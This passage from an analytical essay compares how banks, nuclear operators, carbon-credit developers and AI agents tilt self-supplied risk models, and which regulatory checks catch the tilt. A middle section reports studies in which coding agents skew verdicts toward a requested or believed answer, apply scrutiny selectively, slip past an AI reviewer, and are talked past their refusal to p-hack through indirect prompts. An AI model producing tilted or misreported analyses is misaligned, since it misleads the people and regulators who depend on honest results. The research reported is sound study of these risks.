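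Giles and Coglianese studied 95 auditor-approved projects that were later rejected or suspended. In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra objects that, from the 2,485 projects on its register, they picked ones already known to have overstated their credits. This is a fair objection to any claim about how often audits fail. The 95 are under 4% of the register, though nobody has examined all the others as closely. The sample is still good evidence that an audit can miss serious overstatement.

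Changing who pays the auditor would remove one source of bias, but even an independent auditor couldn't observe the deforestation that would have happened without the project. California's experience suggests that more review of the same kind would not help much. An outside verifier, a registry and the Board all check a project there before it receives credits, and the projects that Badgley and colleagues criticised had passed all three checks because they followed the rules.

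### Baselines set by the standard-setter

In November 2023 Verra released VM0048, a method that takes most decisions about the baseline away from developers. It starts from the average past deforestation of a jurisdiction, such as a state or province. Independent contractors map the risk of clearing across that area, and each project's baseline is its share of the jurisdiction's total, based on the mapped risk. A developer can no longer choose the reference region or project a steep trend into the future.

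Calyx Global's *VM0048/REDD analysis pt. 2*, which examined a draft of the new method, compares the regional total to a pie that all projects share. Under the old methods, ten developers in one province could each use the area around the road with the most deforestation as their reference region, and their baselines could add up to more deforestation than the province had ever had. Under the new method, a higher baseline for one forest means a lower baseline elsewhere.

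The evidence of the new method's effect is still mostly a forecast. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* applied the new risk maps to 15 established projects in Brazil and estimated that they would receive about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose 50% or more, some could lose 90%, and a few would gain slightly. The firm calls the analysis preliminary, and no credits had yet been issued under the method. The size of the cuts suggests that many developers had benefited substantially from the old freedom to choose baselines. It doesn't show that the new baselines are right, because the analysis compares two forecasts. A 40% cut would be far too small if Brazilian projects were as over-credited as those in the *Science* study, but that study did not include Brazil.

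Developers can still choose where to put a project. West, Bomfim and Haya warn that developers may pick forests that the map rates as threatened but that they know are safe, perhaps because the soil is poor or the owner would never sell. Suppose the map gives the invented project a baseline of 500 hectares a year, but the developer knows that the forest would lose only 200 without the project. The project would earn 120,000 credits a year without preventing any clearing. The provincial total could still be exactly right, because the other 300 hectares could be cleared in forest that isn't enrolled in any project.

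## What AI agents do with open analytical choices

A forest developer who wanted the highest permitted baseline needed skilled people to spend time trying several mapping methods and reference regions. An AI agent is a language model that writes and runs computer code, then uses the output to choose its next step. It can try a hundred versions of an analysis in about 15 minutes. Miao and colleagues put the cost at $1.68.

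Agents are also easier to study than banks or carmakers. A researcher can give the same agent the same data many times, change one sentence of its instructions, and see whether the result changes.

### Forty runs on one question

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole study 20 times from scratch, using international surveys from 1985 to 2016. Each time, it had to write a plan before analysing any data, carry it out, and then choose a verdict: support for the hypothesis, lack of support, or not testable. The rules included "Do not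 tune results".

With no further steering, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code usually put the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals into the same equation, while Codex and the human teams tested them separately. No agent's model matched any of the sampled human models on all 174 choices the researchers recorded.

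The answers varied less than the methods. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The agents had been told in their instructions that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made the answers more alike.

In a separate test, the agents tried to reproduce 72 published results from that earlier study. Working from its description of the method, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the results and Codex for 78%, but neither matched all the figures exactly for more than about 1%. With the original program code, they matched essentially everything. The published description left out four choices about the sample, such as how to treat a survey code that meant "no answer" to the income question. A regulator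 who specifies a method in words may leave similar gaps without noticing.

### Similar estimates and opposite verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but also told the agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that concluded "support" |
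|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to favour the hypothesis | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, default | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to favour the hypothesis | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdicts almost completely reversed. To see how this can happen, suppose a run tests the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for six policies. Five of the six estimates are negative, but only one is statistically significant. If a rule requires four significant negative estimates, the agent must conclude that the data don't support the hypothesis. Without a rule, it can write that five of the six estimates are negative, as predicted, and conclude that the data do support it.

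In one run, Claude Code made a similar argument, citing 16 of 18 estimates that pointed in the predicted direction. This is weak evidence because the estimates use the same respondents and can share the same error. Miao and colleagues analysed data from the same survey programme and found that 71% of 4,392 acceptable analyses gave a negative estimate, though the median effect was close to zero.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to plans that left out a decision rule, meaning a statement of which results would count as support. Their own counts suggest that this explains only a small part of it:

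| Claude Code plans | Default prompt | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| With a decision rule | 11 runs, none concluded "support" | 8 runs, 6 to 8 concluded "support" |
| Without a decision rule | 9 runs, 2 concluded "support" | 12 runs, at least 10 concluded "support" |

If the instruction had only made decision rules rarer, the 12 plans without one would have led to about 2.7 support verdicts at the default rate, and the eight plans with one to none. The actual total was 18. Some of the remaining rules were probably easier to satisfy, since strict counting rules fell from six plans to two. But most of the change seems to have come when the agent wrote its conclusion. Eight plans contained a rule, but only two conclusions quoted one. So requiring a rule in the plan is not enough unless someone also checks the conclusion against it.

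The estimates may also have moved more than the summary suggests. Claude Code's share of significantly negative estimates rose by about two-fifths. With only 20 runs per group, this could be chance or a real effect too small for the experiment to confirm. Codex's share of significantly positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but an agent looking for negative results would also report fewer positive ones.

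### When a stated belief is enough

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a gentler prompt, which told each agent that it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies but did not ask for any particular result. The average estimate hardly changed. Support verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

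Miao and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their agents, mostly Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, studied immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question, the researchers gave 20 runs one belief and another 20 an opposing one. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and among those the two groups' answers differed in line with the assigned beliefs on all four questions.

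The two groups estimated how much support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and their estimates differed by 2 percentage points on average. That gap is half the width of the range containing the middle 95% of acceptable estimates. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link, the groups' estimates were still 0.8 points apart.

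Miao and colleagues compare the 2-point gap with a 2.8-point gap between human teams with opposing views. The human figure is doubtful because of the coding error that Auspurg and Brüderl found, but that error doesn't affect the gap between the agents.

Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and could see the results of all earlier rounds. At the end, it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. The two groups' estimates were almost the same in the first round, but the gap widened over the later rounds and again when the agents chose what to report.

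The logs show part of how this happened. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent said that differences between countries probably distorted the estimate, and planned to adjust for them. That was a sound reason to adjust, and in these data the adjustment made a positive result slightly less likely. The bias came from looking for faults only when the result was unwelcome, as may have happened with JPMorgan's spreadsheet.

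The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One belief against none | Two opposing beliefs |
| Mention of the belief | At the start | At the start, with a reminder in every round |
| Main choices | Planned before any results | Revised over ten rounds with results in view |
| Estimate compared | Average of all the estimates in a run | One estimate chosen from 100 |

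The two studies are compatible. Agents in the first study had little chance to react to unwelcome results, so they most resemble the second study's agents in round one, when there was almost no gap. But nobody has tested the differences between the studies one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The models also differed, although Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running GPT-5.4.

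"Belief alone" also slightly understates what the second study's prompts contained. They told the agents to analyse the data rigorously, but also to "trust your own judgment about which findings are most credible and important". This doesn't ask for a particular result, but it invites an agent to favour findings that fit its belief.

### Measuring how unusual an analysis is

Miao and colleagues also use their agents' runs to judge analyses by other people. They collect thousands of analyses that pass review and ask how far out a reported result lies among them. If $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection and $t_0$ is the reported result, the "m-value" is

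$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}$$

If only 1% of the acceptable analyses give a result as low as the reported one, the reported result has an m-value of 0.02, however sound its analysis looks in isolation. A collection of analyses for one question cost about $100.

If human researchers had picked their analyses at random from the same collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Of the 897 human analyses, 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and those analyses could have low m-values for that reason alone.

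The m-value also depends on which choices the agents consider. If every agent leaves out the same earthquake, an estimate that leaves it out will look ordinary.

### Direct and indirect requests for a result

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs on three datasets. The researchers used two Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. The prompts ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible, through a neutral version, to openly encouraging the agent to search for support.

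Telling the agents that a hypothesis was plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference, much as in Alizadeh and colleagues' study. Asking them to look for support had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most insistent prompt than under the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

An AI auditor read the full record of each run. It rejected 21 to 23% of the runs with neutral or belief-only prompts and 53 to 57% of those told to seek support. The record may have included the instruction to seek support, which would make those runs easier to spot. The prompts still shifted the results among the runs that passed. Even at a 57% rejection rate, a user needs only two or three attempts on average to get a run approved.

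In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex data from four published studies that had found little or no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused an open request for significant results as misconduct. A less direct request got past the refusal and led them to search systematically, which inflated the estimates more where the study's design left more choices open. Thomas and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that AI systems p-hack without human direction, but Balani and Panda's account of it doesn't support that reading.

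Balani and Panda tested only how a language model reports results, leaving it no analysis to do. They gave it ready-made summaries of four kinds of result: a real effect, an apparent effect with another cause, a reliable finding of no effect, and a study too small to tell whether there was an effect. Each summary came with one of four prompts, and an AI judge compared the 480 responses with the correct interpretation.

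With a neutral prompt, the model misreported one of 120 results. When the prompt demanded only brutal criticism, the model wrongly cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 responses and misreported the small study in 21 of 30. When the prompt asked for the strongest positive case, the model misreported the small study in all 30 responses, but mostly in the opposite direction, by claiming too confidently that there was no effect. Only five of the 480 responses made a result sound better than it was.

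In this test, the model was much more likely to dismiss a real effect than to invent one. This matters for risk estimates because a company that wants a low estimate would benefit if real evidence of danger were dismissed. But the result comes from a single experiment with invented data, and Claude Code's 18 support verdicts show that an agent can also lean heavily toward finding support.

### When the model also produces the data

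Researchers also use language models to label texts, for example to mark which sentences in a party's manifesto are right-wing, and then run statistical tests on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) call it "LLM hacking" whenever the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

Researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, treating the conclusions from human labels as correct. With GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, the labels produced a false effect in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. GPT-4o's overall error rate, the average across the two kinds of hypothesis, was 31%. The smallest models' overall error rate reached 50%.

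These were honest errors, but a dishonest researcher could often produce them on purpose by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. Where there was a real effect, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models lowered the first two figures to about 70% and 68%.

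Those seven models, with at least five prompts each, gave a researcher at least 35 combinations to choose from. Each combination produced a false effect about 27% of the time. If their errors were independent, four combinations would give a 72% chance of at least one false effect, about the same as all 35 gave in practice. The combinations evidently tend to produce false effects on the same hypotheses, so they give a researcher less room to tilt the result than the same number of independent combinations would.

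The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than today's, so the error rates may no longer apply. Better models made fewer errors, though the improvement slowed as the models grew larger.

Choosing a model to label the data makes permitted choices harder to distinguish from falsification. Many of the labels may be false, even though the researcher changed none by hand and can defend the choice of model.

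### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting the data, so that nobody can fit the plan to the results. It works poorly when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can try every prompt in private and then preregister the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues propose that the researcher instead settle the procedure on current models, preregister it with precise criteria for which future models are eligible, and then run it on the first eligible model released.

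The researchers tested the idea with 20 models and 11 set-ups, which varied the prompt and other settings, on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 academic reviews from 2020 was AI-written, and the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models compared the food diaries of 100 people on two consecutive days, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. A set-up counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

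On the review task, 17 of 23 successful hacks failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diary task. In a run that the researchers preregistered in March 2026, six of seven failed. Testing on the next model detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

On the diary task, a model that answered at random would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. About 24% of all the valid results that Thomas and colleagues published for this task crossed the threshold, compared with 27% of those where the same set-up had succeeded on the previous model. Earlier success therefore barely raised a set-up's chance of succeeding again, so the test mainly shows that lucky results seldom repeat. On the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, while only about 12% of all results crossed the threshold,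 so some of those set-ups did have an effect that lasted from one model to the next.

The method is still useful when a hack worked only by luck, because the researcher could not have selected the result from a new model. But a researcher could secretly preregister several hacks and publish only the one that survives. If each hack has a 26% chance of carrying over and they are independent, the chance that at least one of five does is 78%. Thomas and colleagues suggest a public registry, which would let readers see the other four.

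Waiting for a new model also can't correct a bias in the plan. If a lender preregisters a data window with no recession, every model that follows the plan will estimate losses from the same good years. The experiments covered only labelling, so they don't show whether the method would restrain an agent that chooses its own data window or scenarios.

### Tilt without an instruction

None of these studies found that agents favour a convenient answer when the prompt contains no belief or preference. They were unlikely to find this, because the agents had no client waiting for approval and nothing to gain from a particular result. The experiments show how agents respond to other people's wishes and beliefs, but provide little evidence about whether agents have leanings of their own.

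A stated belief had a large effect only in the experiment where agents could see their results, revise their methods and choose what to report. Everyday work often resembles that experiment. A person who asks an agent to improve a model several times gives it the same opportunities, and may mention in passing which answer they hope for. It is reasonable to expect some bias toward that answer, though its size would depend on the agent. Claude Code and Codex responded quite differently to the same instruction, and later versions of either could differ again.

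These results are harder to apply to safety models. Someone who models how a system could cause harm, to decide whether it may run, has to choose which events to consider as well as how to analyse the data. At Fukushima, the choice of events changed the estimate by 10 metres. The agents in the experiments did not have to make this choice, because the researchers supplied both the dataset and the question. An agent writing a safety model would have more freedom to tilt the result, but it might also be more careful when lives depend on the answer.

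A more direct test would be to ask many agents to model the hazards of the same system, tell half of them that its owner urgently needs approval, and compare which hazards each group leaves out.

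## Which checks catch a tilted model

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, an AI reviewer passed most of the agents' analyses, although agents with opposite beliefs had reached systematically different answers. Supervisors of banks, nuclear plants and carbon projects have had the same difficulty. A reviewer who checks one submission at a time against the rules will usually find that it complies.

Regulators can also compare a model's predictions with what happened (backtesting), or compare the answers that different modellers give for the same case (benchmarking). They can do the calculation themselves, prescribe some of the inputs, or set a minimum for the result. They may also hear from someone inside the company who knows how the work was done.

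To see how these checks differ, split the estimate that company $j$ reports into parts:

$$X_j=\theta+W+B+b_j+e_j$$

Here $\theta$ is the true risk, and $W$ is an honest error that all modellers share, perhaps because their records contain no severe recession. $B$ is a tilt common to the whole industry, $b_j$ is the company's own additional tilt, and $e_j$ is its own honest error. Backtesting compares $X_j$ with outcomes that depend on $\theta$ and luck, so with enough outcomes it can measure the sum of the other four terms. Benchmarking subtracts other companies' estimates, which removes $\theta$, $W$ and $B$. A regulator that repeats the calculation with its own choices can measure $B$ as well, but will miss $W$ if it uses the same records. In a single case, none of these comparisons can separate a tilt from an honest error of the same size.

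### The checks in each case

| Case | Check in place | Why it missed the tilt | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| German banks' PDs | Supervisor's approval of each model | The error came in with new loans | Researchers compared PDs with defaults and with other banks' estimates for the same firm |
| JPMorgan's VaR | The bank's own model review | Staff hurried the reviewers, who missed a formula error | Trading losses, then inquiries by the bank and the Senate |
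| EU stress tests | Supervisors' examination of each projection | Published results did not show what the old model would have given | Researchers estimated the missing figure |
| Fukushima | The regulator's review of TEPCO's estimate | The accepted method left out the earthquake | The tsunami, then court records |
| Hamaoka | Nine years of review by the NRA | The NRA saw only the simulations that Chubu Electric submitted | A tip, then the contractor's original reports |
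| Car CO2 figures | Supervised laboratory tests | The rules allowed most of the preparation | Drivers' fuel records |
| Volkswagen diesels | Laboratory tests of exhaust | Software recognised the test | Measurements on ordinary roads |
| Tropical forest credits | Outside auditors | Auditors checked only that developers had followed the method | Researchers rebuilt baselines and compared similar forests |
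| California's forests | Regional averages and three reviews | Owners chose which forests to enrol | Researchers recalculated the averages by tree species |
| AI agents' analyses | An AI reviewer | Each analysis looked sound by itself | Repeated runs with opposite beliefs |

Someone was reviewing the work in every case, but the problem came to light through information the company had not prepared for the reviewer, such as default records, fuel logs or a contractor's files. At Fukushima, no such information emerged until the tsunami struck.

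The table makes reviews look worse than they are, because a tilt that a reviewer stops in time rarely becomes a public case. Bank supervision better shows what reviewers can find, since it is the most developed regime for checking models that firms supply themselves.

### What a thorough review finds

In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began examining the models that the largest euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The ECB's project report, *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigators checked whether the models met the rules and whether their results were reliable and comparable. They recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe.

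Most of the problems in credit models were outside the basic calculation of default rates. In more than 70% of the investigations of models for consumers and small firms, the ECB had no severe criticism of how the bank had calculated yearly and long-run default rates. But 67% produced at least one severe finding on the probability of default (PD), and 95% of those that examined the loss given default (LGD) produced at least one on the LGD. For loans to larger companies and banks, where defaults are rare and data scarce, 96% of the investigations produced a severe finding on the PD or the LGD.

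The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, including some still in preparation. About three-quarters contained at least one limitation, such as a ban on using a model for certain loans or an order to raise a parameter. The ECB estimated that these limitations and the model changes it approved would add about €275 billion, or 12%, to the risk-weighted assets covered by the models. On average, this lowered a bank's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by 0.71 percentage points.

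When it announced the results, the ECB (2021) said it had found that the banks held more risk than they had estimated. The 12% does not measure gaming, though, because some findings arose from national supervisors' different readings of the rules or from unclear earlier guidance. The ECB also acted at once on faults that had lowered a bank's capital requirement, while other corrections could take more than 18 months, so the total gives most weight to errors that had favoured the banks.

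In the review, the ECB dealt with permitted choices less firmly than with broken rules. It was more likely to tell a bank to change its calculation where the rules were precise, and often asked for better documentation, analysis and justification where the bank was free to design its own approach. A bank can justify a convenient choice and keep it, but later reviewers can test the written reason and check whether the bank made the opposite choice when that was convenient.

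### When closer monitoring backfires

If a regulator will see everything a bank learns, the bank may choose to learn less. In Leitner and Yilmaz's example, described earlier, a bank that owed $1 preferred to build only a coarse model under full monitoring. If the bank owes only 80 cents, its shareholders bear more of any loss and gain more from knowing which projects are bad. Under full monitoring they can expect 15 cents with the fine model and 12.5 cents with the coarse one, so the bank builds the fine model and the regulator should look at everything.

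Leitner and Yilmaz find that, for a given level of monitoring, a bank produces less information when it has more debt or when its existing assets lose value. Lighter monitoring can persuade a weak bank to build a better model, but if the bank has very little interest in good information, monitoring would have to be so light that the regulator would learn little from the model. In that case, the regulator does better to monitor fully and accept a coarse model.

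The German evidence suggests that full monitoring may suit many lenders. The German lenders' interest rates seemed to reflect risks missing from their reported PDs, so they apparently wanted information about those risks to price loans. They would probably have gathered much of it under closer supervision too.

Leitner and Yilmaz also show that when public models become more precise, banks produce more information of their own, and the regulator may then want to monitor more. A regulator with a good model of its own therefore doesn't necessarily need fewer inspections.

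### What backtesting can detect

Backtesting sounds like the most direct check, because it compares the model with reality. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans that default independently and gives them a PD of 0.5%. It should see about five defaults in a year. A supervisor who rejects the model at ten or more defaults will make two kinds of mistake:

$$\Pr(X\ge 10\mid \text{PD}=0.5\%)\approx 3\%,\qquad \Pr(X\ge 10\mid \text{PD}=1\%)\approx 54\%$$

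The number of defaults follows a binomial distribution. The test wrongly rejects an accurate model about 3% of the time. If the stated PD is 0.5% but the true PD is 1%, the test detects the error only about 54% of the time. Understating the PD by half lowers the capital requirement by about a quarter. If the supervisor rejects models at eight or more defaults, the test detects the error 78% of the time but also rejects 13% of accurate models.

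More data would solve the problem if loans defaulted independently. With five years of data, the supervisor could reject the model if 35 or more loans defaulted. That would keep the false alarm rate near 3% and detect a true PD of 1% about 99% of the time.

But borrowers tend to default together in a recession. If defaults are as correlated as the capital formula assumes, ten or more will occur about 15% of the time even when the PD is 0.5%. To bring false alarms back down to 3%, the supervisor would have to raise the threshold to about 28 defaults, and the test would then catch a true PD of 1% only about 9% of the time. Five years of data contain only five observations of the economy, however many loans there are. The German study partly avoided this weakness by comparing two groups of loans from the same banks in the same years, so both groups went through the same recession.

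The test is even weaker for rare events. Suppose an operator estimates that a disastrous flood happens once in 10,000 years, but the true rate is once in 1,000. At the true rate, the chance of a flood during 40 years of operation is about 4%. If no flood happens, the record fits both figures almost equally well. A regulator who relies on that record therefore has almost no basis for correcting the model unless the flood happens.

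*Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013) makes a similar point about bank capital. Losses should exceed a bank's capital in only one year in a thousand. If supervisors counted only such years, a bank could understate this risk tenfold and escape notice for a hundred years on average.

Trading models are much easier to test because they make a prediction every day. JPMorgan reported an average VaR of $67 million for the first quarter of 2012, while its old model gave $129 million. If the old model was right and daily results followed a normal distribution, losses would have exceeded $67 million on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over 60 trading days, a supervisor would expect 12 such losses instead of three, enough to raise an alarm within the quarter. But a backtest works only if the losses are measured honestly. The bank supplied those figures as well as the model, and its traders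 were making losses look smaller by choosing favourable values for their positions.

### Penalties for unlikely losses

Regulators can use backtesting to influence which model a bank reports. Colliard describes a "hidden model" problem, in which the bank knows which risk model is right, the regulator doesn't, and a more optimistic report lets the bank lend more with the same capital. Honest model error calls for better statistics, but solving a hidden model problem requires giving the bank a reason to tell the truth.

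His solution is to penalise a bank whose losses were unlikely under the model it reported. Suppose a safe bank has a 90% chance of low losses and a risky bank a 60% chance. If they used standard risk weights instead of their own models, they would expect profits of €9 million and €7 million. The regulator sets penalties that leave the following amounts:

- A bank that reports the safe model keeps €10 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high.
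- A bank that reports the risky model keeps €7 million either way.

The safe bank expects €9 million from telling the truth. A risky bank that claims to be safe expects only €6 million, so it also does better by telling the truth. The regulator doesn't need to find out which bank is which. But this works only if the two models' predictions differ enough. If the risky bank had an 85% chance of low losses, it could expect €8.5 million from lying, and the penalty would no longer deter it.

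Supervisors already use a simpler version for trading models, adding to a bank's capital requirement when its losses exceed its VaR too often. Colliard cites studies showing that the VaR figures banks reported before the financial crisis were, if anything, too cautious. This fits his theory, since banks could be penalized for understating their risk, but it doesn't show that penalties are enough. Colliard also cites *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014), which found that banks understate their trading risk more when they are short of capital.

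The penalties fail when the evidence arrives after the bank has collapsed. Suppose two models give the same probability for every loss up to 6% of a bank's loans and differ only on the chance of larger ones. A bank that reports the optimistic model may need capital of only 4%. A loss of 5% bankrupts it without showing which model was right. A loss of 8% would be evidence of which was right, but by then the shareholders have nothing left for the regulator to take. Colliard's example is Dexia, a bank that had good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation.

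He considers three solutions. The regulator could rescue failing banks only if they had reported high risk, and let their shareholders keep some value. It could require every bank to hold enough capital to survive until the evidence appears, but safe banks would then lend less than they should. Or it could let banks that report high risk keep more profit, at public expense. The first gives the best result in his theory, but a government would have to use public money to reward the owners of a failed bank for having reported high risk.

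If the regulator can't use penalties, Colliard recommends making capital requirements less sensitive to the bank's report. A flatter risk-weight curve would reduce the reward for lowering a PD estimate, but it would also require too much capital from safe banks and too little from risky ones.

The same reasoning applies outside banking, but punishing a firm once the evidence appears can be harder than in banking. A nuclear operator may owe far more than it can pay after a meltdown, and a forest developer may have sold all its credits before anyone compares its forest with neighbouring forests.

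### Comparing banks on the same loans

Benchmarking compares banks' estimates for the same loans, so it doesn't need to wait for defaults. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of the same loans to governments, banks and companies. *Do not blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that 22 of the banks came within one percentage point of a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, and that the outliers differed by up to two points in either direction. A bank that reports 12% where its peers would report 10% has risk-weighted assets about a sixth lower for the same loans.

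The European Banking Authority compares banks' estimates on common portfolios every year. Using the same loans for every bank rules out one innocent explanation for low estimates, that a bank has safer customers. A Basel study that used banks' own portfolios found average risk weights for home loans ranging from 5% to 80%, but nobody could tell from the range alone how much of it reflected real differences in risk.

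Benchmarking can't detect a tilt that all banks share. If the true PD is 1% and every bank reports 0.8%, no bank stands out. If one bank instead reported the correct 1%, it would look too cautious, and its managers might wonder why they need more capital than their rivals. Among the German banks, internal-ratings PDs were too low on average, so comparing those PDs only with each other would have missed most of the problem.

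The loans that banks have in common also usually go to large, well-known borrowers, about whom a bank has little private information. Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low PDs is stronger for opaque borrowers. A benchmark is therefore least useful for the borrowers whose PDs banks can most easily tilt.

Colliard adds that benchmarking may discourage a bank from developing a better model, because an innovative model's estimates can differ from those of competitors' models. Supervisors can reduce this danger by investigating outliers rather than treating them as proof of error. Firestone and Rezende's results suggest checking whether the bank's estimates are low on nearly every loan, or low on some and high on others.

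### Repeating the calculation

A regulator that recomputes a result can find tilts that the whole industry shares, but only if it makes its own choices. Rerunning TEPCO's 2002 calculation or Chubu Electric's 20 simulations would have confirmed the submitted results.

The US Federal Reserve goes further in its stress tests and projects banks' losses with its own models. This prevents a bank from revising its model after seeing the scenario, as European banks may have done. But it gives banks a reason to influence the Fed's models or adjust their business to suit them. In September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite comments on its models and scenarios every year and to average results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outsiders can now help find the Fed's mistakes, but banks have more reason to point out errors that raise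 their capital requirements than errors that lower them.

Recomputation needs staff, data and often expensive software. A regulator that can't repeat every calculation can recompute a random sample. If it recomputes one case in ten, a company that has tilted 30 cases has about a 96% chance of having at least one of them examined. This works if the recomputation is sensitive enough to reveal the tilt in a single case, as it probably would have been for Hamaoka's method 2.

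### Fixed inputs and the output floor

If the regulator supplies an input, the company can no longer choose a convenient one. It can still choose where to apply the input, as forest developers can under Verra's new maps, or lobby over its value, as carmakers did over the plug-in hybrid factor.

Banks face a softer restriction called the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017. A bank may use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets (RWA) can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard risk weights would give:

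$$\text{RWA}=\max\left(\text{RWA}_{\text{models}},\ 0.725\times\text{RWA}_{\text{standard}}\right)$$

Arnal and Lannoo repeat a Basel Committee example in which a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard calculation gives 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank must use that figure and needs a third more capital than its models imply. Lowering its PDs further would not reduce the requirement, and the bank could raise them a good deal without needing more capital, so the floor removes its reason to tilt the models.

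The floor, set at 72.5% of standard risk-weighted assets, doesn't catch a tilted model whose result stays above it. Suppose two banks each have standard risk-weighted assets of 100. One lends only to very safe borrowers, and its untilted model gives 50. The other should report 85 but tilts its model to get 73. The floor raises the first bank's figure to 72.5, which increases its capital requirement by 45%, but doesn't change the second bank's figure.

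The usual objection to floors is that they penalise good models. GlobalCapital's *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*, an opinion piece written while the rules were still a proposal, adds that a bank has little reason to maintain a sophisticated model if the benefit is negligible. It also points out that supervisors can already reject models they don't trust.

Colliard has a different objection, to the leverage ratio (a minimum ratio of capital to assets that ignores how risky the assets are) and to floors based on standard risk weights. These rules mainly restrict the safest banks, because their risk-based requirements are the lowest. Those banks then lend less, and interest rates rise. Riskier banks that the rules don't restrict can earn more from each extra loan, so they have more reason to find an optimistic model that lets them lend more. In his theory, this can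 make risky banks riskier. The effect depends on safe and risky banks competing for the same borrowers. With a single bank, the ratio only reduces misreporting. Colliard shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is.

In reply to the first objection, Arnal and Lannoo say that the floor does not prohibit models. A bank can still use them to lower its total risk-weighted assets by up to 27.5% compared with the standard calculation. They argue that the floor is necessary because large differences between banks persisted even after the ECB's review. They also find no evidence that capital requirements have limited lending in the euro area. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, puts the eventual increase in risk-weighted assets at about €500 billion, or 8% on average.

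Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports that a senior official at France's banking supervisor disagrees that the floor is still needed in its present form. The official argues that the ECB's review and later repairs to credit models have already dealt with the differences. The Basel studies that Arnal and Lannoo describe can't settle this because they were done before the ECB finished its review. A new comparison on common portfolios would be better evidence, though it would not reveal a tilt that all banks share.

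The objection is right about the safe bank in the example, which the floor burdens only because other banks may have tilted their models. But a supervisor who sees a figure of 50 often can't tell whether the bank reporting it has tilted its model. The floor limits the damage when the other checks have failed, though safe banks bear much of the burden.

### Where the floor stands in late 2026

The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025. It is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, the bank in the Basel example would face a floor of 77, barely above the 76 from its models, so the rule has little effect on such a bank so far.

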